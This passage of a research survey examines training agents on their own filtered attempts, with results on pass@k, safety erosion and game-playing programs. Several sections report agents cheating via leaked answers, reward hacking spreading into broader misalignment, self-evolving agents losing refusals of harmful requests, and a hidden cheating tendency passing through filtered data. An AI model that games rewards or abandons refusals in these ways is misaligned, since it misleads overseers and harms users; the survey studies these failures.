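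They tested the resulting agents on 12 combinations of small model and benchmark. A score of 0 means no improvement on the small model, and 100 means the agent matched the version that the small model's developers had trained to follow instructions.

| Filter | Overall | Tool use | School mathematics | Programming | Competition mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | 26.13 | 32.62 | 39.88 | 27.89 | 4.12 |
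| Behaviour only | 30.66 | 46.23 | 47.50 | 28.90 | 0.00 |
| Both | 53.29 | 95.05 | 69.49 | 48.62 | 0.00 |

The agent scored 5.80 before this training, so both filters left useful data. Filtering by behaviour scored higher than filtering by outcome, but the difference is too small to settle which is better, because it is averaged over only 12 combinations and comes mostly from tool use. However, the outcome-filtered agent completed no working training run in two of the 12 combinations, which never happened to the other two agents.

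The advantage of using both filters is much larger and appears on three of the four benchmarks. More data cannot explain it, since every recording that passes both filters also passes each one separately. A likely reason is that each filter removes recordings the other would keep, because a careful procedure does not always produce an improvement and a careless one sometimes does by luck.

The outcome filter also removed most attempts at hard mathematical tasks. Gao and colleagues explain that these attempts rarely led to a measurable improvement, so the final agent had little to learn from on competition mathematics. As in the robot experiments, filtering only for success fills the training data with easy cases unless someone controls the mix of easy and hard tasks.

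Changing how recordings are collected can also improve agents' behaviour. The researchers gave the frontier models extra instructions about the known mistakes, which raised the share of usable recordings from 42% to 56% in samples of 100. They tested the trained agents without these instructions, so the agents had to learn the better habits from the recordings, much as the robot policies in *ReGuide* learned from guided attempts.

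*ClawTrack* (2026) also supports examining behaviour, using a larger set of recordings, again from frontier models. It compared 5,000 randomly chosen trajectories with correct outcomes against the 5,000 with the highest scores for step quality. Training on the second set raised the score for solving a task at least once in three attempts by 10, 16 and 19 points on three sizes of model. Scoring the steps increased the models' input text by about 21%.

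### What a successful ending leaves out

The most serious problem with judging by success alone is that an agent can succeed in a way it shouldn't repeat. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) notes that some successful trajectories depend on a leaked answer or evade a condition of the task. Training on them would teach the agent to look for leaks. A filter therefore has to check that the agent reached the result legitimately, and Gao and colleagues likewise remove recordings in which they detect cheating.

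It should also check whether the agent responds to what it finds. *LiteCoder-Terminal* (2026), which trains agents to work at a computer's command line, uses a language model to remove teacher trajectories that repeat the same command, ignore error messages or assume success without verifying it. An attempt can show any of these faults and still succeed, as the programming agents that read files in long loops did. *Quality, Not Just Outcome* (2026) proposes a way to examine coding agents with less compute, using a description of each step that software can extract from an ordinary event log without running a model.

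Some failed attempts are worth keeping in the training data for the same reason. An agent may diagnose a fault correctly, recover from two errors and then run out of time. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* keeps such trajectories if the agent used logs, test results and error messages to guide its decisions. This retains information that filtered behaviour cloning discards, although the failed ending may have to be removed before a model is trained to imitate the rest.

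Even within a good trajectory, some steps are more useful for training than others. The AREX paper identifies the steps where an agent first found relevant evidence, abandoned a wrong candidate or summarised its progress before continuing. After training on whole trajectories, the model's loss was still 19% to 29% higher on these steps than on ordinary ones. Extra training on them helped more than the same amount on randomly chosen steps, which lowered the BrowseComp score from 82.5% to 74.1%. The steps were marked only in trajectories with a verified correct answer, so this selection also depended on both outcome and behaviour.

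A language model reviewing behaviour can make systematic mistakes. For example, it may rate trajectories with confident explanations too highly, and an agent trained on its choices would then learn to sound confident. An agent that trains on its own attempts for several rounds can adapt to the reviewer, whereas the studies of step quality described here mostly use recordings from a fixed set of teachers, which cannot adapt.

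On WebArena, checking only behaviour or only outcomes is not enough. Patel and colleagues filtered attempts only by behaviour, and by the second round three quarters of the accepted attempts were failures. Filtering only by outcome would have excluded all failures, but it would have accepted attempts that gave up immediately on any of the 38 tasks for which "not applicable" counts as correct. An agent trained on those attempts would have learned to give up on tasks it could do.

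## Language-model agents: fewer solutions and unintended changes

Most of the gains in the previous section are higher success rates on the first attempt. An agent can achieve these by more reliably finding solutions it could already find, without learning to do anything new, and it may lose other solutions. Training can also change behaviour that no judge scored, such as whether the agent refuses a harmful request.

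### Reliability and range

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

Pass@1 is the ordinary success rate, and pass@100 is the share of tasks the agent solves at least once in 100 attempts. One can rise while the other falls. Suppose half of an agent's tasks are easy and half are hard.

| | Success per attempt, easy tasks | Success per attempt, hard tasks | Average pass@1 | Average pass@100 |
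|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 40% | 5% | 22.5% | 99.7% |
| After training | 90% | 0.1% | 45% | 55% |

Training has doubled the agent's success rate on a first attempt, but its chance of solving a hard task in 100 attempts has fallen from 99% to about 10%. Russo's theorem rules out such a loss for a policy that copies its successes exactly. But a real network uses the same weights for every task, so training on successes from easy tasks can also change what it does on hard ones.

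In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in models trained by reinforcement learning, mostly on mathematics and programming. The models learned only from their own attempts, which a program scored by checking the final answer or running tests on the code. The trained models solved more problems on the first attempt, but the original models caught up and then overtook them when allowed tens or hundreds of attempts per problem. On one mathematics benchmark, an original model with 32 billion parameters led its trained version by about nine points at 128 attempts. Yue and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning made correct solutions more frequent without adding new ones. Training on a stronger model's answers, by contrast, extended the range of problems a model could solve.

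One objection is that a model with many attempts can reach the right answer by faulty reasoning. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) counts an attempt only if the reasoning is also correct. By that measure, a trained 32-billion-parameter model did better than the original model at every number of attempts up to 1,024. But Yue and colleagues had checked some of the original model's reasoning by hand on an easier benchmark, and found at least one sound solution to 24 of the 25 hardest problems it had answered correctly. Lucky guesses may explain part of the pattern in mathematics, but probably not in programming, where a program is very unlikely to pass every test by luck.

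### Longer training

Another reply was that the training had been too short or had covered subjects the models already knew well. ProRL (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for much longer, with a penalty for moving away from a reference model that was periodically reset. It reported that the trained model solved problems the original model could not.

In *The Invisible Leash?*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), who include four of ProRL's developers, then counted which questions the model had gained and lost, allowing up to 16,384 attempts per question. The second version of ProRL solved 48 questions that the original model never did, 39 of them outside mathematics, but it never solved 175 of the 2,563 questions that the original could, so longer training removed more solutions than it added. On a hard graph-colouring task, its first-attempt success rate was 96%, compared with the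 original's 12%, yet both solved every question within 2,048 attempts. On a puzzle about counting legs, its first-attempt success rate was 28%, compared with the original's 4%, but within 1,024 attempts it solved only 30% of questions, compared with the original's 40%.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, explain why the losses can outnumber the gains. Reinforcement learning often samples eight attempts per problem. A single success suggests a success rate of about one in eight, which already puts pass@256 at almost 100%. Further training on that problem can hardly raise pass@256, but it still concentrates the model on the solutions it samples most often. Only problems where all eight attempts fail leave room for improvement. When the researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model on those problems alone, its pass@256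 on difficult mathematics tests rose above the original model's.

They turned this into a method that gives most of the weight to problems with no successes so far. The table gives results on a test of olympiad problems, where a program checks the answers. All three trained models used a form of reinforcement learning that gives successes less weight than failures, which already limits the loss of solutions. Ordinary REINFORCE, which weights successes and failures equally, lowered pass@256 on the same test to 68.7%.

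| Training | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.5% | 78.5% |
| 20 passes through the problems | 38.5% | 73.7% |
| 5 passes | 36.3% | 77.4% |
| Mostly problems with no successes | 37.1% | 78.5% |

Stopping early kept most of the gain in pass@1 and avoided most of the loss in pass@256. Shifting weight to unsolved problems avoided the loss entirely. Filtered behaviour cloning could not use this second method because it discards failed attempts. When all eight attempts at a problem fail, the model can learn only by becoming less likely to repeat them.

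*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) offers a way to reconcile the two sides. In its controlled experiments, reinforcement learning raised pass@128 only if pre-training had covered the task only lightly and the practice problems were slightly too hard for the model to solve reliably.

### Tasks with many steps

Agents have more room to improve than models that answer a question in a single step, because small improvements multiply over a long task. If a task needs ten correct decisions in a row and the agent gets each one right half the time, it succeeds once in 1,024 attempts, and its pass@100 is 9%. If training raises its accuracy on each decision to 80%, without teaching it any new action, it succeeds about once in nine attempts, and its pass@100 is almost 100%.

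Golubev, Trofimova and colleagues (2025) tested filtered behaviour cloning in *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning*. They had a 72-billion-parameter model attempt 7,249 software repairs ten times each and kept the 6,548 attempts whose code passed the tests. They then trained the model once on these attempts, skipping any step that had caused a formatting error, and continued with reinforcement learning. The training data included neither human demonstrations nor trajectories from a stronger model.

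| Stage | Pass@1 | Pass@10 |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 11.4% | 31.0% |
| After copying its own successes | 20.5% | 43.0% |
| After reinforcement learning | 39.0% | 58.4% |

Both measures rose at both stages, so these results show no sign of the trade-off that Yue and colleagues found. But ten attempts are too few to tell whether the original model would have caught up after hundreds. Its main weakness was badly formatted commands, so some of the first gain probably came from learning to write valid ones.

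Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, compared learning from practice with copying an expert, allowing 64 attempts. Their agent answered questions by searching a small collection of paragraphs. The most interesting questions needed two searches in sequence, such as finding a film's director and then that person's nationality. One copy of a 7-billion-parameter model trained by behaviour cloning on 200 expert trajectories, which the researchers built from the dataset's annotations. Another copy trained on the same 200 problems by reinforcement learning, with a program checking its answers against the correct ones.

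On 100 new two-step questions, the original model solved 77 at least once, the expert-trained copy 73 and the practised copy 81. The practised copy solved five questions that the original missed and missed one that the original solved, a difference that would arise by chance about one time in five. The evidence that it outperformed the expert-trained copy is stronger, since it solved nine questions that the expert-trained copy missed and missed only one that the expert-trained copy solved. Practice did not improve the success rate on the first attempt, which was 36.3% for the original and 33.5% for the practised copy.

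Here, copying the expert narrowed the model's behaviour. In 64 attempts at a question, the original model tried an average of about 40 different sequences of searches, compared with 46 for the copy trained through practice and 15 for the copy trained on expert demonstrations. If a model can already do a task in many ways, training it on a few hundred uniform demonstrations may therefore reduce its range more than practice does.

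Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) ran a larger set of experiments in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, and the trained agents outperformed the original models at every number of attempts up to 128. The tasks were programming with feedback from tests, using software tools, querying databases and crossing a grid with hazards. The agents were trained by reinforcement learning without human demonstrations, and a program judged the results. On command-line tasks, the original model assigned nearly as high a probability to the trained agent's individual actions as to its own, but whole successful trajectories were far more probable under the trained agent, as the arithmetic above would suggest.

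*Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* reports a conflicting result, that base models catch up on agent tasks. Differences in task length and the number of attempts may explain some of the disagreement. By late 2026, the evidence that self-training mainly makes models favour solutions they could already find was strongest for short mathematical problems. On longer tasks, trained agents often found solutions that the original models didn't find in any practical number of attempts. Yue and colleagues had proposed multi-step interaction as a way to overcome the limit they found.

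Most of this evidence comes from reinforcement learning, which also uses failures. *MAI-UI Technical Report* (2025) describes filtered behaviour cloning for an agent that operates mobile apps. Training on the agent's own successes, it says, brings pass@1 closer to what the agent can achieve in many attempts, while new trajectories, some from human annotators, raise that limit. The developers therefore mix both kinds of trajectory in every round.

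### Better recoveries, worse single steps

Zhu and colleagues also found that a 4-billion-parameter agent did worse on the programming task after training when it had fewer turns. With the full ten turns, the trained agent solved 59.0% of problems in at least one of eight attempts, compared with 48.3% for the original. With a quarter of the turns, it solved 29.2%, compared with 34.0% for the original.

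To find out why, the researchers put both models in the same situations and scored their next actions. The trained agent's actions were better in only 47% of situations on the programming task and 43% on the grid task. But after the researchers deliberately introduced a mistake, its actions were better in about two thirds of situations on both tasks. The agent had become better at recovering from errors but no better at avoiding them. During training on the programming task, the average quality of individual steps fell while the final reward rose.

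If the reward depends only on the final result, an agent that makes three mistakes and repairs them gets the same reward as one that makes none. This does little harm when the agent is drafting code, but it matters if a mistake deletes a database or sends a payment. Giving each training task a random turn limit and telling the agent how many turns were left largely removed the problem. The agent then solved 38.1% of the programming problems with a quarter of the turns and 61.2% with all of them, and the quality of its individual steps no longer declined.

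### Learning to act instead of refusing

Some changes that aren't scored are ordinary forgetting, such as SIMA 2's losses in mathematics and coding. Others affect what the agent is willing to do. An agent that refuses a task doesn't complete it, so a filter that keeps only completed tasks also removes refusals from the training data. Patel and colleagues' filter explicitly removed refusals.

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) measured safety before and after three kinds of self-training. In Absolute-Zero, a model invents coding problems and learns to solve them through reinforcement learning, and a program runs the code to check the answers. In AgentGen, a model generates environments and trains on planning tasks within them. In SEAgent, a model operates a computer and practises the kinds of task it has recently failed.

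Safety declined in all three, even when the self-generated data contained nothing explicitly harmful. Absolute-Zero's safety fell gradually over 200 training steps. The original SEAgent refused harmful instructions and avoided phishing pages, but after self-training it carried out the instructions and clicked on the pages.

These results compare the same model before and after training, so they do not show whether the same amount of training on other people's coding problems would have done as much damage. Some of the Absolute-Zero models were also base models, which had not been trained to refuse harmful requests as assistants usually are. The results are good evidence that self-training can weaken safe behaviour, but weaker evidence that this happens because the agent produced the data itself.

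In other experiments, the weights stayed fixed and the agents stored lessons from earlier tasks to read before new ones, much as the agents of Sarukkai and colleagues used their own successes as examples. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, tested seven models this way, using lessons only from harmless tasks. *SEABench* (2026) searched for situations where pressure from users or the environment would lead a self-improving agent to misbehave.

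| Agent and study | Source of the lessons | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder-480B (Shao and colleagues) | Software repairs | Harmful coding requests refused | 99.4% | 54.4% |
| GPT-4o (Zhao and colleagues) | Harmless web tasks | Harmful web requests carried out | 37% | 50% |
| GPT-4o (Zhao and colleagues) | Harmless household tasks | Harmful household requests carried out | 21% | 29% |
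| Agents on three models (*SEABench*) | Tasks chosen to provoke failures | Attempts with a safety failure | 24% | 32% |

The *SEABench* agents also became more capable, completing 47.2% of their tasks, up from 35.7%. Because the benchmark is designed to find bad cases, its failure rates don't indicate how often agents would fail this way in ordinary use.

Zhao and colleagues ruled out the explanation that longer prompts distract the model from its safety training. When they replaced the lessons with extra instructions of the same length, GPT-4o carried out 38% of the harmful web requests, close to the original 37%. They also read cases that had turned from safe to unsafe and found that most of the lessons responsible described how to complete tasks, such as opening an object and placing something inside. Retrieving more of these lessons made the agent less safe, although each one was harmless.

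Training an agent on the same trajectories might encode this tendency in its weights, where it would be harder to remove, but the memory experiments did not test that. An agent trained only on human demonstrations could become less likely to refuse tasks only if the demonstrators had sometimes refused them.

An agent can also suddenly learn bad behaviour from its memory. Shao and colleagues simulated a customer-service agent for 100 rounds. Its behaviour was stable until it granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. By round 60 it had begun to treat refunds as a way to get good ratings, and its safety fell sharply.

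### When cheating spreads

A policy can learn to exploit a judge's mistakes (see the section on repeated self-training). In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a language model that learned to cheat for reward also began to misbehave in other ways.

*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) found the same link in its own reinforcement-learning runs. Scores for misaligned behaviour rose clearly at about the time a model started cheating, but not in runs where the model never learned to cheat. When the training prompts presented cheating as acceptable in that setting, a technique called inoculation prompting, models that cheated scored about the same on misalignment as models that had never cheated.

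The researchers then tried to get the same protection by training a model beforehand on invented documents that described such cheating as compatible with good behaviour. The model came to endorse that view, even under adversarial questioning, but this did not prevent the wider misalignment.

If a judge accepts a cheating attempt, filtered behaviour cloning will copy it, so a developer who finds one exploited loophole should also test the agent's behaviour elsewhere. However, neither result comes from filtered behaviour cloning, and the mechanism seems to depend on what a language model has learned about cheating from text, since the same action had different effects depending on how the prompt described it. A robot policy trained only on demonstrations of hanging tape might exploit its pixel check without its other behaviour changing, because nothing in its training connects that trick with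 other kinds of misconduct.

### Traits that pass through filtered data

A filter can remove only what it can detect, and in 2025 Cloud, Le and colleagues described a case, which they called subliminal learning, where the data seemed to contain nothing to detect. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026), which reuses their code, describes the procedure. Researchers tell a model in its prompt that it loves owls. This teacher model then continues sequences of numbers, and a filter removes any output that refers to owls. The researchers train a fresh copy of the original model on the remaining numbers by ordinary supervised learning. As a control, they train a second copy on numbers from a model without the owl prompt.

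Students often acquire the teacher's preference. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes a student that named cats as its favourite animal and started answering with cat puns. The trait also passed through code and written reasoning, which are closer to what an agent produces. The effect appeared when teacher and student shared a base model.

Later work suggests that students can pick up more than simple preferences this way. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), students trained on unrelated data from a teacher skilled at counting letters improved their own letter-counting accuracy from 27.3% to as much as 59.8%. Students also picked up a hidden tendency to cheat from data containing only numbers, and tried to cheat in 58.3% of episodes.

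Researchers disagree about how general the effect is. Many of the experiments used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original network unchanged, and *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to that method. In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026), AI agents investigating the question found that transfer of a preference for cats rose and then fell as the set of added weights grew. When transfer failed with a large set, training added weights only in the network's early layers restored it. Transfer therefore depends heavily on training settings. Cloud and colleagues also found the effect in OpenAI models, but OpenAI does not disclose how its service fine-tunes them, so those results can't settle the dispute.

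An agent that trains on its own output always shares a base model with its teacher. If subliminal learning occurs in such a system, a trait from an earlier round might persist even when each round restarts from the same pre-trained model, as Amin and colleagues do, because the recordings could pass it on even if none of them displayed it. But subliminal learning only passes on traits that the earlier policy already had, and the experiments on it used language models rather than robots.

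Repeated rounds of training do not seem to make unintended changes much worse. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) followed seven traits through successive generations of models, each trained on the previous one's output. The traits usually faded or held steady. In the rare runs where a trait grew stronger, the model's writing got worse, which might alert a developer to the problem.

### How well the remedies work

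Filtering trajectories can prevent much of the damage that training on them does to an agent's abilities. *daVinci-Agency* (2026) trained the model GLM-4.6 on its own trajectories from 1,181 tasks. The model's average score on five tests fell from 0.405 to 0.205 after training on unfiltered trajectories, but rose to 0.421 after training on only high-quality ones. In theory, training on unselected output should leave a model unchanged on average, so the loss without filtering is a large departure from theory. The tests measured software engineering and other task skills, so the result doesn't show whether the filter also protected safety.

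Explicit safety data has helped less. Shao and colleagues gave one Absolute-Zero model brief safety training after its self-training. Its rate of safe responses rose only from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below the rate before self-training. Mixing safety examples into every round, as developers do with retained demonstrations, might work better, but they didn't test this.

Shao and colleagues tried instructing the agents with a memory to treat stored lessons as references and decide independently. With this instruction, the coding agent's refusal rate rose from 54.4% to 66.9%, about a quarter of the way back to its original 99.4%.

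Zhao and colleagues gave agents a mix of harmful and harmless tasks. Storing examples of refusals reduced unsafe behaviour, even when the stored examples also included harmful tasks the agent had carried out. But the agents also began refusing harmless requests, so developers who add refusals to the data have to test usefulness as well as safety.

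## Game-playing programs: new moves and lost human conventions

In most games the rules determine who won, so a program's attempts are always scored correctly. Scoring errors are one of the main difficulties in training robots and web agents on their own attempts, and without them the other conditions for useful practice are easier to see. Between 2016 and 2022, researchers combined human games with practice in several ways, often removing one component to find out what it contributed. Human examples proved unnecessary in Go, but without them programs learned almost nothing from practice in StarCraft and Minecraft. In Diplomacy, a program that had practised only against itself played well with copies of itself but much less well with other players.

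### AlphaGo: the weaker network guided the search better

AlphaGo was the first program to beat a professional at full-sized Go. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes its training, which began with behaviour cloning on 30 million positions from an online Go server. The cloned network predicted the human move 57% of the time. A copy of it then played against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself. The copy learned by REINFORCE, with a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and used no more human games. After this training, it beat the cloned network in more than 80% of their games. It also won 85% of its games against Pachi, a strong search program, without using search. The best earlier network trained only by copying had won 11% of its games against Pachi.

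AlphaGo did not simply play the practised network's favourite move, however. It simulated many continuations from each position, and at each point in a simulation it followed the move with the highest

Q + u, where u is proportional to P / (1 + N).

Q is the average result of the simulations that have used the move so far, N is the number of those simulations, and P is the probability that a policy network assigns to the move. At first, few simulations try a move with a low P, however good it may be.

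AlphaGo played better when P, the move probabilities in its search formula, came from the cloned network than when they came from the stronger, practised one. The researchers presume this is because people choose from a varied set of promising moves, while reinforcement learning concentrates on the single best one. They report no test of this explanation, but the formula shows how it could work. Suppose two moves look equally good so far, and the cloned network gives them probabilities of 40% and 30%, while the practised network gives them 95% and 1%. With the cloned network, the search tries the second move after one visit to the first. With the practised network, it visits the first move 95 times before trying the second, which may be too late if the second move is better.

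On this account, practice had made the policy more successful but less varied, much as fine-tuning later did to Longhini and colleagues' simulated robots. The loss of variety did no harm when the network played alone, but it mattered when another part of the program needed alternatives to choose from.

The practised network was still the better source of data for judging positions. AlphaGo's value network predicts the winner from a position. When the researchers trained it on complete human games, it memorised the results, because successive positions in a game differ by only one stone but share the same result. Its error was 0.19 on those games and 0.37 on new ones. The researchers therefore had the practised network play 30 million games against itself and trained the value network on one position from each. The error was then 0.226 on the training positions and 0.234 on new ones. AlphaGo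 was also stronger with a value network based on the practised policy than with one based on the cloned policy. The finished program therefore used the policy cloned from human games to suggest moves and the value network trained on self-play to evaluate positions.

### AlphaGo Zero: search as the teacher

A year later, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues removed the human games altogether, as they describe in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017). AlphaGo Zero began with random moves and improved by a form of expert iteration. In every position, the current network guided 1,600 simulations, and the share of simulations that went to each move became the target for the next network. If π is the search's distribution over moves, z the eventual result, and p and v the network's predictions of the two, training reduces

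(z − v)² − Σ π log p,

plus a small penalty on large weights. The first term teaches the network to predict the winner, and the second teaches it to choose moves as the search did.

This works only if the search plays better than the network that guides it. The search still played far better at the end of the longest training run, when the network had an Elo rating of 3,055 alone and 5,185 with search. On that scale, a lead of 200 points corresponds to winning about three games in four.

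The program trained only on the latest 500,000 games, none of them human. Theory suggests that this is the riskiest way to collect data over many rounds, yet the program's strength rose smoothly, without the cycles or forgetting that the researchers had expected from earlier work. Several design features probably helped. The rules determined the result of every game correctly. A new network began generating games only if it beat the current best one in more than 55% of 400 test games. The researchers also added random noise to the move probabilities at the start of each search. For the first 30 moves of a game, the program chose moves in proportion to how often the search had tried them, which kept the openings varied.

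After three days and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to none against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. To find out what human data would have contributed, the researchers trained a network of the same design to imitate human moves. The table compares the networks on a set of professional games that none of them had trained on.

| Network | Professional moves predicted | Error in predicting the winner |
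|---|---|---|
| Trained on human games | 54.3% | 0.207 |
| Trained by self-play for 3 days | 49.0% | 0.177 |
| Larger network, self-play for 40 days | 51.3% | 0.180 |

The network trained to imitate people predicted their moves better than the self-taught network but played worse. With search added to both, the self-taught player overtook the imitator within 24 hours of training. A drop in how often an agent matches human moves is therefore poor evidence that the agent has deteriorated. According to the paper's table of results, the self-taught networks also predicted the winners of the professionals' games better, although the main text states the opposite.

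The 40-day version also beat AlphaGo Master by 89 games to 11. Master used the same learning algorithm but started from human games and also relied on hand-designed descriptions of the board, so the match doesn't isolate the effect of the human data.

### Moves that people had not played

In the second game of its 2016 match against Lee Sedol, AlphaGo stunned many professionals with a shoulder hit, a stone placed diagonally above an opponent's stone. Lee studied the board for 12 minutes before replying, according to a Manning textbook. AlphaGo had begun by copying human games. A program that starts this way can still learn moves that people would not usually play, as long as it has another way to evaluate them, in this case search and self-play.

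In its training games, AlphaGo Zero rediscovered several corner sequences that professionals use. After 47 hours, the one it played most often was an invasion at the corner's 3-3 point, but it later played a previously unknown variation more often. It learned ladders surprisingly late, although these long capturing sequences are among the first things human beginners learn.

This kind of discovery is unusually easy in Go because a position offers at most 362 choices, including a pass, and the program can simulate the result of any of them exactly. The added noise gave every legal move some chance of being tried, so if a strange move led to wins, later networks could learn to play it often.

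### StarCraft: human games as a guide to exploration

StarCraft II is a war game in which players build an economy and command hundreds of units in real time. At each step, a player has about 10²⁶ possible actions, and a game takes thousands of steps. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues describe their program AlphaStar in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2019) and explain why the game is hard to learn through practice alone. If a policy that has learned to fight with ground units builds aircraft and uses them clumsily, it loses more often, so reinforcement learning makes it less likely to build them. The policy would benefit from aircraft only after a long series of correct decisions that it is very unlikely to make by chance.

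The researchers cloned an initial policy from 971,000 games played by people in the top 22%. They then trained it by reinforcement learning, with a reward for winning, and continued to use human data in two ways. They penalised the policy whenever its action probabilities moved away from those of the cloned policy. In some games, they also rewarded it for following a strategy taken from a human game, such as the order in which a player had put up buildings.

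An experiment on one map with one of the game's three races measured how much each use of human data contributed. Ratings use an Elo scale on which a program that never acts scores 0 and the game's own "Very Easy" opponent scores 418.

| Use of human data | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| None, practice only | 149 |
| Behaviour cloning, no practice | 936 |
| Practice that starts from the cloned policy | 1,020 |
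| The same, with the penalty for leaving the cloned policy | 1,400 |
| The same, with rewards for human strategies as well | 1,540 |

Without human data, practice produced a player weaker than the easiest built-in opponent. When practice started from the cloned policy, it added only 84 Elo points to what copying had achieved. The penalty added another 380, enough by the usual Elo formula to win about nine games in ten against the version without it. The human games seem to have helped most by continuing to influence what the program tried.

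Vinyals and colleagues say that the penalty kept a wide variety of strategies in use. Forgetting was a separate problem, and the choice of opponents did most to prevent it. A program that practises only against its latest self can cycle, learning to beat strategy A with B and B with C, then losing to A again. In a second experiment, pure self-play reached almost the same rating as the full method, 1,519 against 1,540. But its win rate against its most difficult past version averaged only 46%, compared with about 70% for the methods that also practised against older versions.

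The full system trained for 44 days in a league of agents, some of which were there only to find weaknesses in the others. On the game's public servers, the cloned policy had ranked above 84% of human players, and the final agents ranked above 99.8%. *SCC* (2020), a paper on another StarCraft program, also states that the range of human strategies would be extremely hard to learn from scratch with reinforcement learning.

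### Minecraft: reaching the first reward

In Minecraft, players gather materials and make tools that let them gather further materials. The agent in *Video PreTraining (VPT)* (Baker, Akkaya and colleagues, 2022) plays with a mouse and keyboard, as a person would, at 20 actions a second. To collect one log when it is already facing a tree, it has to hold down the attack button for 60 actions in a row. An agent that chose at random at each step whether to attack would do this about once in 10¹⁸ attempts, so it would almost never have a success to learn from.

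Many online videos show people doing this, but they don't record which keys the players pressed. The researchers paid people to play for about 2,000 hours, recorded their actions, and trained a network on the recordings to infer actions from video. The network can use the frames after an action as well as those before it, which makes inferring an action much easier than choosing the next one. Its keypress predictions were right 90.6% of the time. The researchers used it to label 70,000 hours of video, then trained a policy on the labelled video by behaviour cloning.

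The cloned policy chopped trees, swam and hunted, but it made an average of only 0.19 crafting tables in an hour of play, while the paid players made 5.44. With reinforcement learning, it then learned to make diamond tools, which no program had done before. This takes a skilled person more than 20 minutes and about 24,000 actions.

A penalty also kept the agent close to the cloned policy during this practice. The agent got no reward for later skills, such as smelting iron, until it had mastered the earlier ones. Without the penalty, it forgot the later skills before it could be rewarded for them, and it got no further than early items such as crafting tables. The same kind of penalty kept strategies varied in AlphaStar.

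In 2022, Baker and colleagues called such tasks impossible to learn from scratch, which was true of the methods they tried with these controls. The next year DreamerV3, which learns a model of the game and practises inside it, collected diamonds without any human data, although it used simplified crafting controls and broke blocks faster than a human player can.

### Diplomacy: good play that others don't understand

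In a balanced two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, self-play that converges to an equilibrium produces a policy that does not lose on average, whoever the opponent is. This guarantee does not hold in games where players need each other's help.

Diplomacy is a board game for seven players who compete for control of Europe. In the "no-press" version they cannot talk, and everyone reveals their orders simultaneously. An attack often succeeds only if another unit, possibly another player's, supports that exact attack. Two allies may have several equally good ways to attack a third player, but they gain nothing if they choose different ones.

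Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, trained the program DORA entirely by self-play. Like AlphaGo Zero, it used search to generate better choices for its network to copy. In a two-player version of Diplomacy, DORA averaged 78% against top human players, after a correction for luck. The researchers then trained DORA for the full seven-player game and ran tests with one copy of a program among six copies of another. If all seven players were equally strong, each would average 14.3%.

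| One copy of | Among six copies of | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot, trained on human games | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA | DORA from a separate training run | 3.2% to 7.5% |
| Program that practised from a human-trained start | SearchBot | 36.3% |
| Program that practised from a human-trained start | DORA | 3.2% |

A different program playing among copies of DORA did badly, even if it had been trained with the same method. Each training run seems to have settled on its own conventions, which worked as long as all the players shared them. The program that was first trained on human games did far better than DORA among SearchBots. Its design limited how far it could drift, because the network that proposed orders during practice was trained on human games and then left unchanged. The researchers also stopped training early.

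Earlier work had shown the same pattern. In *No Press Diplomacy*, Paquette, Lu and colleagues (2019) cloned a policy from more than 150,000 human games and then trained it further by self-play. A later paper on Diplomacy notes that the resulting program was stronger among other self-play programs but weaker among programs that imitated people.

That later paper, by Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, builds human play into the planning itself. Each player in the program's simulations seeks a high score but pays a penalty, with weight λ, for departing from a policy cloned from human games. If the cloned policy chooses an order a with probability τ(a), and Q(a) is the score the order would bring, then after enough planning the player chooses it with a probability proportional to

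τ(a) × exp(Q(a) / λ).

Suppose people choose order A 90% of the time and order B 10% of the time, but B's expected score is 0.05 higher. The player chooses B 15% of the time when λ is 0.1 and 94% of the time when λ is 0.01. Lowering λ therefore makes the player more willing to abandon human habits for a modest gain.

The researchers' program, Diplodocus, assumes during training and planning that the players have a mixture of large and small λ, but it uses a very small λ to choose its own orders. It therefore expects the other players to behave roughly like people, and departs from human play itself when it expects a better result from doing so.

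Sixty-two people played 200 games to test four programs. Each game had one program and six people, who knew that a program was present but not which player it was. The table also gives scores from games among programs, including DNVI, which started from a human-trained policy and then practised without any penalty.

| Program | Influence of human play on practice | Score among programs | Score among people | Rank among 43 regular players |
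|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | Stronger penalty | 28% | 27% | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | Weaker penalty | 29% | 26% | 3 |
| BRBot | Practised against the cloned policy | 18% | 23% | 6 |
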